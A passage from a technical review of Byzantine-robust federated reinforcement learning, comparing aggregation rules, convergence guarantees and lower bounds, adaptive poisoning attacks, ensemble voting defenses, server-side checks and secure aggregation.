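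No rule that satisfies the κ inequality can avoid this loss if the server allows for one Byzantine agent. If the four agents that report 0 are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. If instead the agent that reports 5 is honest and one of the others is Byzantine, the honest mean is 1.25, but the rule still returns 0 because the server receives the same five numbers. Allouah and colleagues use this argument to derive the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f).

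Mixing first does not help, because the four zeros still average 0. Centered clipping with a fixed radius doesn't satisfy the inequality, so the rare report can still have a small effect on the result. With τ = 1, the result settles at 0.25 in this round.

With the trimmed mean, the server can learn an entry only if more than f agents have visited it. Suppose there are 20 agents and the server drops the four highest and four lowest values. If four agents report a positive value and the rest report 0, the trimmed mean is 0. If five agents report 5 and the rest report 0, it is 0.42, compared with 1.25 for the plain mean. The importance averaging of Woo and colleagues instead gives nearly all the weight to agents that have visited the entry. This makes learning faster, but a Byzantine agent can control the entry just by claiming many visits.

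The server could ask agents to abstain on states they have not visited and take the median of the remaining reports. It would then need at least f + 1 honest agents to have visited a state to outnumber f Byzantine agents that falsely claim to have been there. Until then, the server must either ignore the state or trust reports it cannot check.

Rules that use whole vectors lose less information than coordinate-wise rules when each agent has visited different states. Suppose each of five honest agents has visited a different state and reports 5 for it and 0 for the other four. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are 0 everywhere, so all the information in the reports is lost. The five vectors are equally far apart, so their geometric median equals their mean, which is 1 in every entry. Centered clipping also approaches the mean after enough passes. Krum returns one agent's table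 and ignores the other four.

Rare events cause a similar error even if all agents visit the same states. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 1. If five agents each try it once per round, the median is 0 unless at least three of them receive the reward. That happens in less than 1% of rounds, so the median averages only 0.09 across rounds. If each agent instead averages 100 tries before it reports, the five reports are close to 1 and so is their median.

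Karimireddy and colleagues show that this bias doesn't disappear with more agents. In their skewed example distribution, the mean is 1.5 and the median about 1.26, even with infinitely many samples. With no attackers present, they also trained a digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. All 16 agents drew from the same data, but each gradient came from a single image. Rules based on the median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the two most common digits' share of the data.

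Larger batches solve that problem only if all agents have similar data. In their study of bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues trained 20 honest agents on digits, again with some digits much rarer than others. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Rule | Same data distribution | Different digits for different agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 |
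| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 |

When agents had different digits, models trained with the last three rules learned only the two or three most common ones. Overall accuracy understates this failure because the rare digits make up so little of the data. Similarly, a shared driving policy could perform well on average but learn nothing from one car's experience on ice. The experiment used images rather than reinforcement learning environments, but the mechanism only requires that few agents see the rare cases.

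### When the plain mean is the better choice

Robust rules are designed to handle agents that may send any update. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study a weaker attack in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. In this attack, some agents have false labels in their data but otherwise follow the protocol. Their example is users who mark spam as ordinary email to mislead a shared filter. Agents attacked this way compute their gradients correctly, but from mislabeled data, so their updates can't be arbitrarily large.

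Let q be the share of poisoned agents, and let A be the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the mean honest gradient. The plain mean is

(1 − q)·(honest mean) + q·(poisoned mean)

so it differs from the honest mean by at most q·A. The lasting error in the squared gradient is therefore of order q²A². For a robust rule it is of order ρ²ξ², where ξ is the largest distance between one honest gradient and the honest mean, and ρ is a coefficient similar to √κ. If A is no larger than ξ, no practical algorithm can improve on the mean by more than a constant factor.

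Suppose A and ξ are equal. Leaving out constants, the lasting errors in units of ξ² are:

| Rule | General form | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | q² | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | q²/(1 − 2q)² | 0.016 | 4 |
| Centered clipping | q | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When 10% of agents are poisoned, the mean and the trimmed mean differ little. The gap becomes large only when nearly half are poisoned, because the trimmed mean then discards most of the honest values along with the false ones.

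Peng and colleagues tested this on image classification with ten agents, one of them poisoned. When each agent held only one class of images, all rules lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least. When all agents had similar data, the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules in the simplest model, but with neural networks all rules came close to the accuracy reached without an attack, except for centered clipping in one test. The test with one class per agent is an extreme case because the poisoned agent held all the training images of its class, so no rule could have learned that class from honest examples.

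The mean can also be the safer choice against an attacker that merely copies an honest agent. In a test by Karimireddy and colleagues, 5 of 25 agents did this, and the honest agents' data differed. Accuracy was 92.7% with the mean, 91.5% with centered clipping, 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% with Krum. The copies only give one honest agent more weight in the mean, but under the other rules they can make that agent seem typical and the others seem like outliers.

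The closest equivalent of a false label in reinforcement learning is a false reward, but its effect on the gradient isn't bounded. A classifier's gradient depends on the difference between the label and a predicted probability, a difference that is never more than 1. A temporal-difference error grows with the reward, and a false reward can be any size. In tests by Ma and colleagues, one poisoned agent in 100 did harm when the attacker had a large budget.

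The argument for the mean could still apply if the agents' software rejects rewards outside a known range. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, and 10% of the agents receive rewards that are too high by up to 1. If all agents have equal weight and update every entry equally often, the false rewards raise the average reward in any state by at most 0.1, and the shared values end up at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 too high, on a scale from 0 to 10. Whether accepting this error is better than using a robust rule depends on how much the environments differ. On Jin and colleagues' windy grid, where one policy suited all agents fairly well, discarding a few honest updates would probably do little harm. In the example with actions L and R, the median reduced the mean return from 8.20 to 5.40 even without an attack.

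The limit on rewards protects the mean only while every agent's software works as intended. An attacker that controls what an agent sends can bypass the limit.

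## What can be guaranteed for value learning and policy gradients when some agents are Byzantine?

When all agents face the same environment, averaging more samples before each report limits the harm that Byzantine agents can do. Maity and Mitra use this in a Q-learning algorithm and prove that its error goes to zero as the agents collect more data, even if a small share of them are Byzantine. For policy gradients, some results guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, and the strongest result needs assumptions that neural networks may not meet. All these results require every agent to have its own copy of the same environment.

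### One precise update instead of many local steps

Maity and Mitra's algorithm, Robust Async-Fed-Q, divides training into epochs, each of which is one round:

1. The server sends out its Q-table, and nobody changes it until the round ends.
2. Each agent takes H steps in its environment. For every state-action pair it visits, it averages the targets r + γ max Q(s',a').
3. It sends these averages to the server, with a 0 for each pair it did not visit.
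4. For each entry, the server computes a trimmed mean of the agents' averages, which limits the effect of extreme values. It then moves the entry part of the way towards the result.

In ordinary federated Q-learning, honest agents' tables drift apart during local steps, even in identical environments. Their reports then vary more, so a Byzantine agent can send a more harmful value without standing out. With a frozen table, the honest agents' averages for each entry all estimate the same number and get closer together as the agents collect more samples.

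The table changes only once per round, but each change is precise, so the agents need only about log(nT)/(1 − γ) rounds, where n is the number of agents and T is the number of steps each one takes. With 2,000 agents, a million steps each and γ = 0.9, that is about 214 rounds. The algorithms of Woo and colleagues would need many more for a group of this size, because their number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of agents.

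### How the error depends on the share of Byzantine agents

Let ε be the corruption fraction and λ the smallest share of its steps that any agent spends on any state-action pair. With high probability, the largest error in the final table is at most about

1/(1 − γ)^(5/2) · [ 1/√(λnT) + ε/√(λT) ]

times the largest reward, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

Both terms come from the noise in the agents' averages. An agent has about λH samples per round for even its rarest pair, and each target can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the noise in its average is about 1/((1 − γ)√(λH)). Combining n agents divides this noise by √n. Byzantine agents can shift the trimmed mean by about ε times the noise in one agent's average, because the server limits anything more extreme. Errors build up over successive states, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The last half power of 1/(1 − γ) comes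 from splitting T steps into about 1/(1 − γ) rounds.

Each agent needs about 1/n + ε² times as many samples as a lone agent would. The second term is larger than the first when ε exceeds 1/√n, that is, when more than √n agents are Byzantine. For 2,000 agents, this threshold is 2.2%, or about 45 agents. Below the threshold, the group keeps its linear speed-up. The table shows how many times fewer samples each agent needs than a lone agent.

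| Agents | No Byzantine agents | 1% Byzantine | 10% Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,667 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 9,091 | 100 |

If 10% of agents are Byzantine, the saving can't exceed a factor of 100, however large the group is. More data from each agent still reduces the error, because T appears in both terms.

The constants in the proof are much less favorable. The theorem requires every honest agent to visit every state-action pair many times in each round, partly because an agent that has not visited a pair reports 0. In Maity and Mitra's grid world, with 5,000 pairs, 2,000 agents and γ = 0.7, this takes about 2 billion steps per agent for 95% confidence.

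The trimmed mean also has very cautious settings. The server uses a random half of the reports to choose a lower and an upper cut-off, then clips the other half to these cut-offs and averages them. The cut-offs are set so that at least 8ε of the reports lie beyond each one. They would therefore cross if ε were more than 1/16, although the paper states the theorem for any Byzantine minority. An additional share is cut off at each end to allow for chance. With 2,000 agents and 2 billion steps each, the cut-offs would then cross if more than about 1% of agents were Byzantine. In one experiment, the server had only 50 reports per entry, so the published cut-offs would cross at any confidence level, and the experiment must have used less cautious ones.

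### Why no algorithm can avoid this cost

The ε/√T term is not a weakness of the trimmed mean. To see why, suppose each agent has a 10% chance of being Byzantine, and there are two possible environments. In the first, an honest agent reports a high reward with probability 5/9 and a low one otherwise. In the second, it reports a high reward with probability 4/9. Byzantine agents always report a low reward in the first environment and a high one in the second. The share of high reports is then

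- first environment: 0.9 · 5/9 = 0.5
- second environment: 0.9 · 4/9 + 0.1 = 0.5

The server receives the same mix of reports in both cases, so it cannot determine which environment they come from, even with more agents.

Maity and Mitra's proof uses the same idea with one state, one action and normally distributed rewards. Each agent sends the server all T rewards it observed. An honest agent's environment is easier to identify from more rewards, so the difference in mean reward that Byzantine agents can hide shrinks as T grows, to about ε/√T standard deviations of the reward. The value of the only action is its mean reward divided by 1 − γ. In at least one of the two environments, any algorithm therefore has an error of about ε/((1 − γ)√T) or more with probability at least 1/4.

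An appendix adds a second action so that agents try the important one only a fraction λ of the time. The unavoidable error then becomes ε/((1 − γ)√(λT)). This result is still labeled a conjecture in the main text, but the appendix proves it for λ up to ½.

The upper and lower bounds therefore depend on ε, λ and T in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors. They differ by a factor of (1 − γ)^(−3/2), which is about 32 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.99. The true effect of Byzantine agents could be much smaller than the upper bound suggests.

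### When each agent sees only part of the environment

Maity and Mitra also cover agents that each visit only some of the state-action pairs. For each pair, the server combines reports only from agents that can visit it. Otherwise, zeros from honest agents that cannot visit the pair could outnumber the informative reports from the few that can.

However, the share of Byzantine agents must then be small among the agents that can visit each pair. Suppose there are 2,000 agents, and 100 of them can visit each pair. If 51 Byzantine agents all belong to the same group of 100, they form a majority and can set that pair's value, although they make up only 2.6% of all agents.

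The error bound uses the size of the smallest such group in place of n. For groups of 100, corruption becomes the larger source of error once more than 10% of a group is Byzantine. The algorithm also needs each agent's group assignment in advance, because Byzantine agents could misreport group membership.

### Tests of Robust Async-Fed-Q

In the grid world with 2,000 agents, corrupting 0.1% of them made the plain mean unusable. With 1% corrupted, the trimmed mean kept the largest error near 0.01, while the values themselves went up to 33.3. In a test with five corrupted agents, four different attacks had almost the same effect, from sending −1,000,000 for every entry to sending the honest mean plus one standard deviation. Collecting 128 times as many samples per round reduced the error about tenfold, close to the factor of 11 that the theory predicts.

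With a fixed total number of samples, about 40 rounds worked best. Fewer rounds gave the table too few updates to converge, and more rounds left too few samples for each update.

Maity and Mitra also tested four small standard tasks with γ = 0.9. Each agent sampled every state-action pair once per round for 120 rounds. The table shows the largest error in the Q-table, averaged over 20 runs.

| | CliffWalking | FrozenLake | Taxi | Blackjack |
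|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 agents, 0.25% corrupted | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 4,800 agents, 0.25% corrupted | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 3,200 agents, none corrupted | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 3,200 agents, 1% corrupted | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Tripling the number of agents should reduce the error by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7. The error fell by a factor of about 2 in the first two tasks, but by only 1.4 in Taxi and 1.2 in Blackjack. The Taxi results are uncertain because a second set of results gives an error of 0.51 for 1,600 agents with no corruption.

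These tests measure errors in values, and Maity and Mitra do not report how well the resulting policies perform. In FrozenLake, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so a policy can lose at most 1. Singh and Yee's bound allows a loss of up to 2 for an error of 0.10, so the measured error guarantees nothing about the policy. In all the tests, values are stored in tables and the agents share the same environment. Maity and Mitra leave value networks and environments that differ between agents to future work.

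The proof requires agents to use only every τ-th transition of their trajectory, so that the samples they keep are nearly independent. A separate test compared this thinning with using all the correlated samples in a six-state environment, where the formula gave τ = 140. With 8,400 steps per agent, the error was 0.02 when agents used every transition and 5.0 when they used one in 140. After thinning, each agent had only two transitions per round to cover 12 state-action pairs, so most of its reports were zeros. Agents should probably use all their data in practice, although the theorem does not cover that case.

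### FedPG-BR: filtering policy gradients

Fan and colleagues proved the first guarantee for federated policy gradients with Byzantine agents in 2021. A round of their algorithm, FedPG-BR, has four steps:

1. The server sends out the policy parameters θ. Each agent plays B episodes and returns its average policy gradient.
2. The server finds all updates that lie within a distance r of more than half of the updates. Of these, it picks the one closest to their mean as a reference.
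3. It averages all updates within r of the reference. If this leaves fewer updates than there should be honest agents, it repeats the filtering with a larger radius.
4. The server then takes a random number of further steps by itself. Before each one, it plays episodes in its own copy of the environment and uses them to correct the averaged gradient.

The correction in step 4 is needed because the agents computed their gradients at θ, but the server has since moved on to new parameters θ'. If μ is the average from step 3 and the server plays one episode, it uses the direction

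g(θ') − ω·g(θ) + μ

where it computes both gradients g from its own episode. The importance weight ω is the probability of that episode under the old policy divided by its probability under the new one. It is necessary because the server played the episode with the new policy. With the settings in the theorem, the server takes about B steps per round on average, with one episode for each. It therefore plays about as many episodes as each agent does.

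The filter relies on σ, the largest distance between the gradient from any single episode and the true gradient. Two honest updates can never be more than 2σ apart, so the filter's larger radius is 2σ. Averaging over B episodes usually brings honest updates much closer together, so the first attempt can use a smaller radius, r. With 10 agents and 100 episodes each, r is about σ. In the end, the filter never removes honest updates, and any Byzantine update that gets through is within 3σ of the true gradient.

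After T rounds, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most

C/(T·B^(1/3)) + 8σ²/((1 − ε)²·n·B) + 96·ε²·σ²·V/((1 − ε)²·B)

where C depends on the problem and V grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. The second term is noise, which more agents reduce. The third is the effect of Byzantine agents, which only larger batches reduce. With 3 Byzantine agents out of 10 and 100 episodes each, the third term is about 250 times the second.

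To reach a given precision, each agent needs about n^(−2/3) + ε^(4/3) times the number of episodes a lone agent needs. With a hundred agents, all honest, each would need about a twentieth as many as a lone agent, compared with a hundredth under a linear speed-up.

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR with 10 agents, 3 of them Byzantine, on CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah. The Byzantine agents sent random vectors, acted at random, or multiplied their gradients by −2.5. In HalfCheetah, all three attacks made plain averaging perform worse than a single agent learning alone, and the random-action attack prevented any learning. FedPG-BR performed about as well as it did with 10 honest agents. Its performance also fell only slightly under an attack they designed to get past the filter, though later attacks are harder to defend against.

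### Doing without the server

FedPG-BR fails if the server is faulty. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) removes this single point of failure with an algorithm called DecByzPG. Every agent sends its update to every other agent and applies a robust aggregation rule to the updates it receives.

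A Byzantine agent can now send different updates to different agents, so honest agents compute different averages and their policies drift apart even though they started from the same parameters. To prevent this, each round ends with an agreement step in which the agents repeatedly exchange their new parameters. Within a large group of honest agents, each exchange at least halves the largest distance between any two agents' parameters, so ten exchanges reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. The agreement step also limits how far the group's mean parameters can move.

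All agents have to use the same batch size in each round. In most rounds they play a few episodes and correct their previous gradient estimate, but occasionally they play a large batch to get a fresh one. They choose between the two at random, using random number generators that all start from the same seed.

DecByzPG requires that fewer than a quarter of agents be Byzantine, while algorithms with a trusted server require fewer than half. It also needs far more communication. With 100 agents, one exchange involves 9,900 messages, which total about 67 gigabytes for a network with 1.7 million parameters, like Gorila's.

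Jordan and colleagues also propose ByzPG, a version with a trusted server. As in FedPG-BR, the server plays its own episodes, which give it information that no Byzantine agent can corrupt. To reach a given precision, each agent needs about 1/n + √(ε/n) times as many episodes as a lone agent. This factor keeps falling as the group grows, even if the corruption fraction stays the same. Without a server, the number of episodes includes a term proportional to ε^(3/2) that adding agents does not reduce.

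In tests on CartPole and LunarLander, 3 of 13 agents were Byzantine, close to the limit of a quarter. Under attack, DecByzPG performed nearly as well as plain averaging did without one, and better than one agent learning alone. The strength of an attack depended on the task. Agents that acted at random hardly affected plain averaging in CartPole but ruined it in LunarLander.

### From a small gradient to a good policy

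The theorems of Fan and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues guarantee only a small gradient, and a policy with a small gradient can still be poor. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible return.

In Res-NHARPG, each agent keeps a running average of its gradients from all previous rounds. These gradients belong to earlier policies and would otherwise be out of date, so the agent plays a second episode each round, with parameters chosen at random between the old and the new ones, to estimate how the gradient has changed. It adds this estimate to the average before including the newest gradient. After t rounds, the average is about as precise as if the agent had played t episodes with the current policy.

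The server combines these averages with a robust rule and takes a step of fixed length in the resulting direction. A Byzantine agent can therefore change the direction of a step but not its length. The server does not run episodes itself, and the algorithm does not need importance weights.

After T rounds, the gap to the best return is at most about

√b/(1 − γ) + 1/√(nT) + c/√T

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is an error that remains if the policy network cannot represent good enough policies, where b measures this limitation. The coefficient c depends on the aggregation rule, and with the best rule it is about 2ε. The last two terms then have the same form as Maity and Mitra's bound, and linear speed-up again survives up to about √n Byzantine agents.

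The best rule is minimum-diameter averaging. If f of the n agents are Byzantine, the server averages the n − f updates that lie closest together. To find them, it has to search through all groups of that size. With 3 Byzantine agents out of 10 there are only 120 groups, but with 10 out of 100 there are 17 trillion.

Ganesh and colleagues also list the trimmed mean as optimal, and it takes little compute. However, its coefficient c contains an extra factor of √d or 2√(n − f), whichever is smaller, where d is the number of parameters. With n = 100 agents, f = 10 of them Byzantine, and any network of more than 360 parameters, c is 0.22 for minimum-diameter averaging but about 2.1 for the trimmed mean, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee any advantage over learning alone. For Krum and the geometric median, c is at least 2 even without Byzantine agents. Maity and Mitra avoid this dependence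 on dimension because they measure the largest error in any single table entry, not the length of the whole error vector.

The theorem also assumes that every change to the parameters noticeably changes the policy's action probabilities (a non-degenerate Fisher information matrix). Ganesh and colleagues note that b is 0 for softmax policies, but a softmax table violates this assumption because adding the same number to all action scores in a state changes no probability. Neural networks can violate it too, for example if a hidden unit has no effect on the output. The assumption holds for some simpler policies, such as certain policies that draw actions from a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the parameters.

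In tests with 3 Byzantine agents out of 10, all six robust rules that Ganesh and colleagues tried reached the maximum return in CartPole within 1,000 episodes. In InvertedPendulum, only minimum-diameter averaging did so under every attack. Agents that took random actions were harder to filter out than agents that sent random vectors or reversed gradients, because random actions change the gradient only indirectly.

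### Who proved what

The table compares the four guarantees for algorithms with a server, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The third column shows how many times more data each agent needs to halve the remaining error. The last two columns give the data each agent needs as a share of what a lone agent would need.

| | What becomes small | Data to halve it | Share of a lone agent's data | 10 of 100 agents Byzantine |
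|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Gradient | 10 times | n^(−2/3) + ε^(4/3) | 9% |
| Jordan and colleagues, ByzPG | Gradient | 8 times | 1/n + √(ε/n) | 4% |
| Ganesh and colleagues, best rule | Gap to the best return | 4 times | 1/n + ε² | 2% |
| Maity and Mitra | Largest error in Q | 4 times | 1/n + ε² | 2% |

Fan and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues both assume bounded rewards, episodes of fixed length and bounded derivatives of the policy. Together, these assumptions limit the gradient from any episode, so the noise in every episode also has a fixed limit, σ. Jordan and colleagues criticise Fan and colleagues for assuming this limit, and assume only a limited variance themselves, but the limit follows from the assumptions both papers share. The practical difference is that FedPG-BR's filter needs to know σ, and this worst case may be far larger than the typical noise.

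A server that plays its own episodes uses its own copy of the environment, so the episodes reveal nothing about the agents' experience. Ganesh and colleagues' objection that this could leak private data is therefore less serious than the problem that the server often has no such copy. They are right that Fan and colleagues prove no linear speed-up and rely on a hard-to-check assumption about importance weights. Jordan and colleagues make a similar assumption.

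Maity and Mitra name Fan and colleagues' paper as the closest to their own and do not discuss the two papers from 2024. They claim the first result in federated reinforcement learning that combines a linear speed-up with a corruption error that vanishes as data accumulate. Ganesh and colleagues had already proved both for policy gradients, apart from the error due to a limited policy network. Maity and Mitra's narrower claim, that theirs is the first such result for federated Q-learning, is more plausible.

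*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already proposed two algorithms for value-based learning with Byzantine agents, one for agents that explore as they learn and one for data collected in advance. Both use a robust mean designed for agents with different amounts of data.

Maity and Mitra provide a lower bound that applies directly to reinforcement learning. Ganesh and colleagues take theirs from ordinary stochastic optimisation and acknowledge that the functions used in its proof may not satisfy their own assumptions. They believe the bound still holds but do not prove it, so the claim that their algorithm handles Byzantine agents as efficiently as possible is unproven. However, a known lower bound for a single learner implies that the algorithm's linear speed-up with few Byzantine agents is optimal.

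## How well do the defenses hold against attackers who adapt?

FedPG-BR performed well in Fan and colleagues' tests, but most of those attacks were not tailored to the server's rule. An attacker who knows the rule can search for the most harmful updates it will accept. When Fang and colleagues simulated such an attacker, policies trained under robust rules lost most of their reward on simple control tasks. A defense that trains several policies separately and has them vote did much better, although the theorem behind it does not explain why.

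### An attack on the update's direction

Fang and colleagues simulated 30 agents, nine of them malicious. The tasks were balancing a pole in Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum, where the maximum returns are 500 and 1,000, and landing a spacecraft in Lunar Lander. They tested six aggregation rules: the plain mean, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, FedPG-BR and FLAME, which discards updates that point in suspicious directions and adds noise to the rest. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker knew the server's rule and every agent's update.

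Earlier attacks mostly tried to move the combined update as far as possible from the update that honest agents would produce. A policy can still improve under such an attack if the update keeps pointing in roughly the right direction. Fang and colleagues' attack instead changed the direction of the combined update, so training drifted towards a poor policy over many rounds.

On Lunar Lander, the attack cut the reward under median aggregation from 219.3 to −33.3. On Cart Pole, it cut FedPG-BR's reward from 500 to 101.4, or to 242.6 when the attacker saw only its own agents' updates. It was the only one of the study's five attacks that seriously harmed FedPG-BR on all three tasks.

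Fan and colleagues' theorem does not rule out such a failure. On Cart Pole, each agent averaged the gradients from 16 episodes for each update. With 30% of agents malicious, the theorem's error term for those agents is larger than σ², where σ is the largest possible error in the gradient from a single episode. The gradient that remains after training can therefore be as large as that error, so the theorem guarantees little about how good the policy is.

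Some aggregation rules failed even against an attack that was not designed to evade them. On Inverted Pendulum, the reward with the trimmed mean was only 152.7 when the malicious agents acted at random.

### Letting several policies vote

Fang and colleagues' defense is an ensemble, a set of policies that decide together:

1. The server divides the agents into K groups, using a hash of each agent's ID (a fixed function that scrambles the ID into a number).
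2. Each group trains its own policy with an ordinary aggregation rule and exchanges nothing with the other groups.
3. After training, an agent runs all K policies in its current state and takes the action that most of them choose.

If actions are continuous, such as the force on a cart, the agent takes the geometric median of the K proposed actions. When Fang and colleagues used either the mean or the trimmed mean instead, the ensemble became vulnerable again.

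With five groups, FedPG-BR's reward under the new attack rose from 101.4 to 500 on Cart Pole, and the trimmed mean's reward under random actions rose from 152.7 to 1,000 on Inverted Pendulum. Every robust rule used inside the groups generally brought the ensemble's reward close to what plain averaging achieved without an attack. Three and seven groups also worked on Cart Pole.

The ensemble loses part of the benefit of learning together, because each of its five policies learns from six agents instead of 30. With a linear speed-up, every agent then needs five times as many samples to reach the same precision. Agents must also store five networks and run all of them for every decision, which may matter for small devices.

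The ensemble can also fail. In *When to Intervene?*, Zheng and Chen (2026) lowered its Lunar Lander reward by an average of between 80 and 219, depending on the rule used within the groups. The attackers made up two of the six agents in each group and knew nothing of the server's rule.

### What the voting theorem covers

Suppose that without an attack, action x gets the most votes in some state and action y the second most. Fang and colleagues prove that the ensemble still chooses x if the number of malicious agents is at most

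(votes for x − votes for y) / 2

rounded down. If y would win a tie, one vote comes off the difference first. The proof assumes the worst about every group with a malicious agent, namely that this one agent controls the group's policy completely. It can then move one vote from x to y, which reduces the lead by two. With five groups, the theorem covers very few malicious agents:

| Votes without an attack | Malicious agents covered |
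|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 |

The experiments had nine attackers, and the theorem could apply only if all nine happened to be in the same two groups. With five groups of six agents and random assignment, the chance of this is about 1 in 6,500. The theorem holds for any aggregation rule inside the groups, so the ensemble's vulnerability when its groups used plain averaging also shows that the theorem did not apply.

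The reward of 500 on Cart Pole therefore depends on the robust rule inside each group. With nine malicious agents, at least three of the five groups have an honest majority in 99.4% of random assignments, and those groups can outvote the others. With 12 malicious agents, the chance that most groups lack an honest majority rises to 34%. Fang and colleagues found that the ensemble also withstood 12 malicious agents on Cart Pole, but a lucky assignment could partly explain this.

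Honest majorities can't be the whole explanation, because the same rules failed without groups even though 70% of the agents were honest. Perhaps the attack damaged the groups' policies in different ways, so they rarely made mistakes in the same state. Measuring the return of each group's policy separately would show whether this is true.

The theorem covers nine malicious agents in every case only if at least 19 groups all agree. With 30 agents, most of those groups would contain one or two agents, so little averaging would remain.

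For continuous actions, the theorem limits how far an attack can move the chosen action. With five groups and two malicious agents, the limit is 6w, where w is the largest distance between one group's action and the combined action before the attack. In Inverted Pendulum, where forces range from −3 to 3, an attack could change the force by up to 3, half the range, if w is 0.5.

Voting also requires groups that would agree without an attack, which is less likely when their environments differ. In the earlier example with actions L and R, suppose three groups come from environment A and two from B. The vote is always 3 to 2 for L, so agents in B never reach their reward, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover even one malicious agent. Fang and colleagues tested what they call a heterogeneous setting, but they only added zero-mean random noise to the rewards, so the best policy stayed the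 same.

### Checks a server can make

A server with its own copy of the environment can compare the agents' updates with results from episodes it runs itself. FedPG-BR's server runs its own episodes, but uses them only to correct the agents' average for changes in the policy during the round. This correction does not remove errors already in the average, which helps explain why the attack on FedPG-BR succeeded.

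FLTrust, one of the rules that Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, describe, uses the server's data more directly. The server computes its own update u₀ and gives agent i's update gᵢ the weight

wᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, u₀))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. An update at an angle of 60° gets a weight of 0.5, and one at 90° or more gets none. The server also rescales every update to the length of u₀ before taking the weighted mean. The result can therefore never point against u₀ or be longer than it, however many agents are malicious.

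This protection depends on how accurate u₀ is. A server that plays few episodes gets a noisy u₀, and malicious agents can still turn the result away from u₀, though by less than 90°. The server's environment also has to resemble the agents'. In the example with L and R, a server with a copy of A would give every agent in B a weight of zero, because their gradients point in the opposite direction to u₀. The shared policy would end up always choosing L, which earns nothing in B.

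The server can also test policies before accepting them. Ma and colleagues tested every submitted policy, which reduced the damage from reward poisoning but did not eliminate it. Testing only the combined policy requires fewer tests, but a single round of a gradual attack is hard to detect. Suppose an attack lowers the return by 2 per round, and single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 100. If the server plays ten episodes with the old policy and ten with the new one, the difference between their mean returns has a standard error of about 45. Detecting a drop of 2 would take about 20,000 episodes with each policy. After 50 rounds the return has fallen by 100, and eight episodes each with the current policy and the one from before the attack are enough to detect the drop. The server should therefore keep older policies, periodically compare the current one with them, and revert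 if the return has fallen.

This does not help against an attack that only stops the policy from improving, because the return that honest training would have reached is unknown. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for classifiers. A company whose model reaches 80% accuracy under attack may never find out that 85% was possible.

All these defenses assume that an attacker can't create as many agents as it likes. If a system has 100 honest agents and its rule tolerates 10% malicious ones, 12 fake agents are enough to exceed the limit. Fake agents are also a problem for the voting ensemble, because each can fall into a different group. The server should therefore verify who is behind each agent and assign the IDs itself, so that agents can't influence which group they join.

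### When the server sees only the sum

An update can reveal an agent's private experience, so some systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server recover only the sum of the updates. If four honest agents send 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2 and a fifth sends −92, the server gets −84. The sum would be the same if all five agents had sent −16.8. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual values, or at least comparisons between them. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental tension between privacy and robustness.

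One way to reduce the conflict is to limit what agents can put into the sum. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), each agent encrypts its update with a short key, and the server adds up the encrypted updates. A second, smaller aggregation then gives the server the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the total. Each agent also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the update is within a size limit without revealing the update.

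Earlier systems did this less efficiently or were easier to disrupt. In EIFFeL, each agent's work grows with the square of the number of agents. ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages to sum the updates of 1,000 agents, and RoFL has to abort if an agent disrupts the protocol. Armadillo needs three rounds regardless of how many agents take part, but its tests assume that at most 5% of agents are corrupt and that the server follows the protocol. *TAPAS* (2026) divides the work between two servers and enforces an exact limit on every entry of an update.

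A size limit does not control direction, so its value depends on how many agents are malicious. Suppose every honest update has length 1, but the updates are so noisy that their mean has a length of only 0.3. If a share q of the agents is malicious and each of their updates also has a length of at most 1, the progress that remains in the honest direction is at least

0.3·(1 − q) − q

This value is 0.29 when 1% of agents are malicious and 0.24 when 5% are. With 30%, as in Fang and colleagues' experiments, it is −0.09, so the combined update can point the wrong way even though every agent stays within the limit.

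Other protocols compute a robust rule without revealing the updates. The protocol by Kasyap and colleagues uses several servers and keeps the updates private as long as at least one server is honest. The servers work on encrypted values and decrypt intermediate results only after multiplying them by a secret random number. If three distances are 4, 9 and 100 and the secret number is 7, the decrypted values are 28, 63 and 700. The order is the same, so the servers can still select which updates to keep, but decryption also reveals the ratios between the compared values. The protocol supports Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, among other rules.

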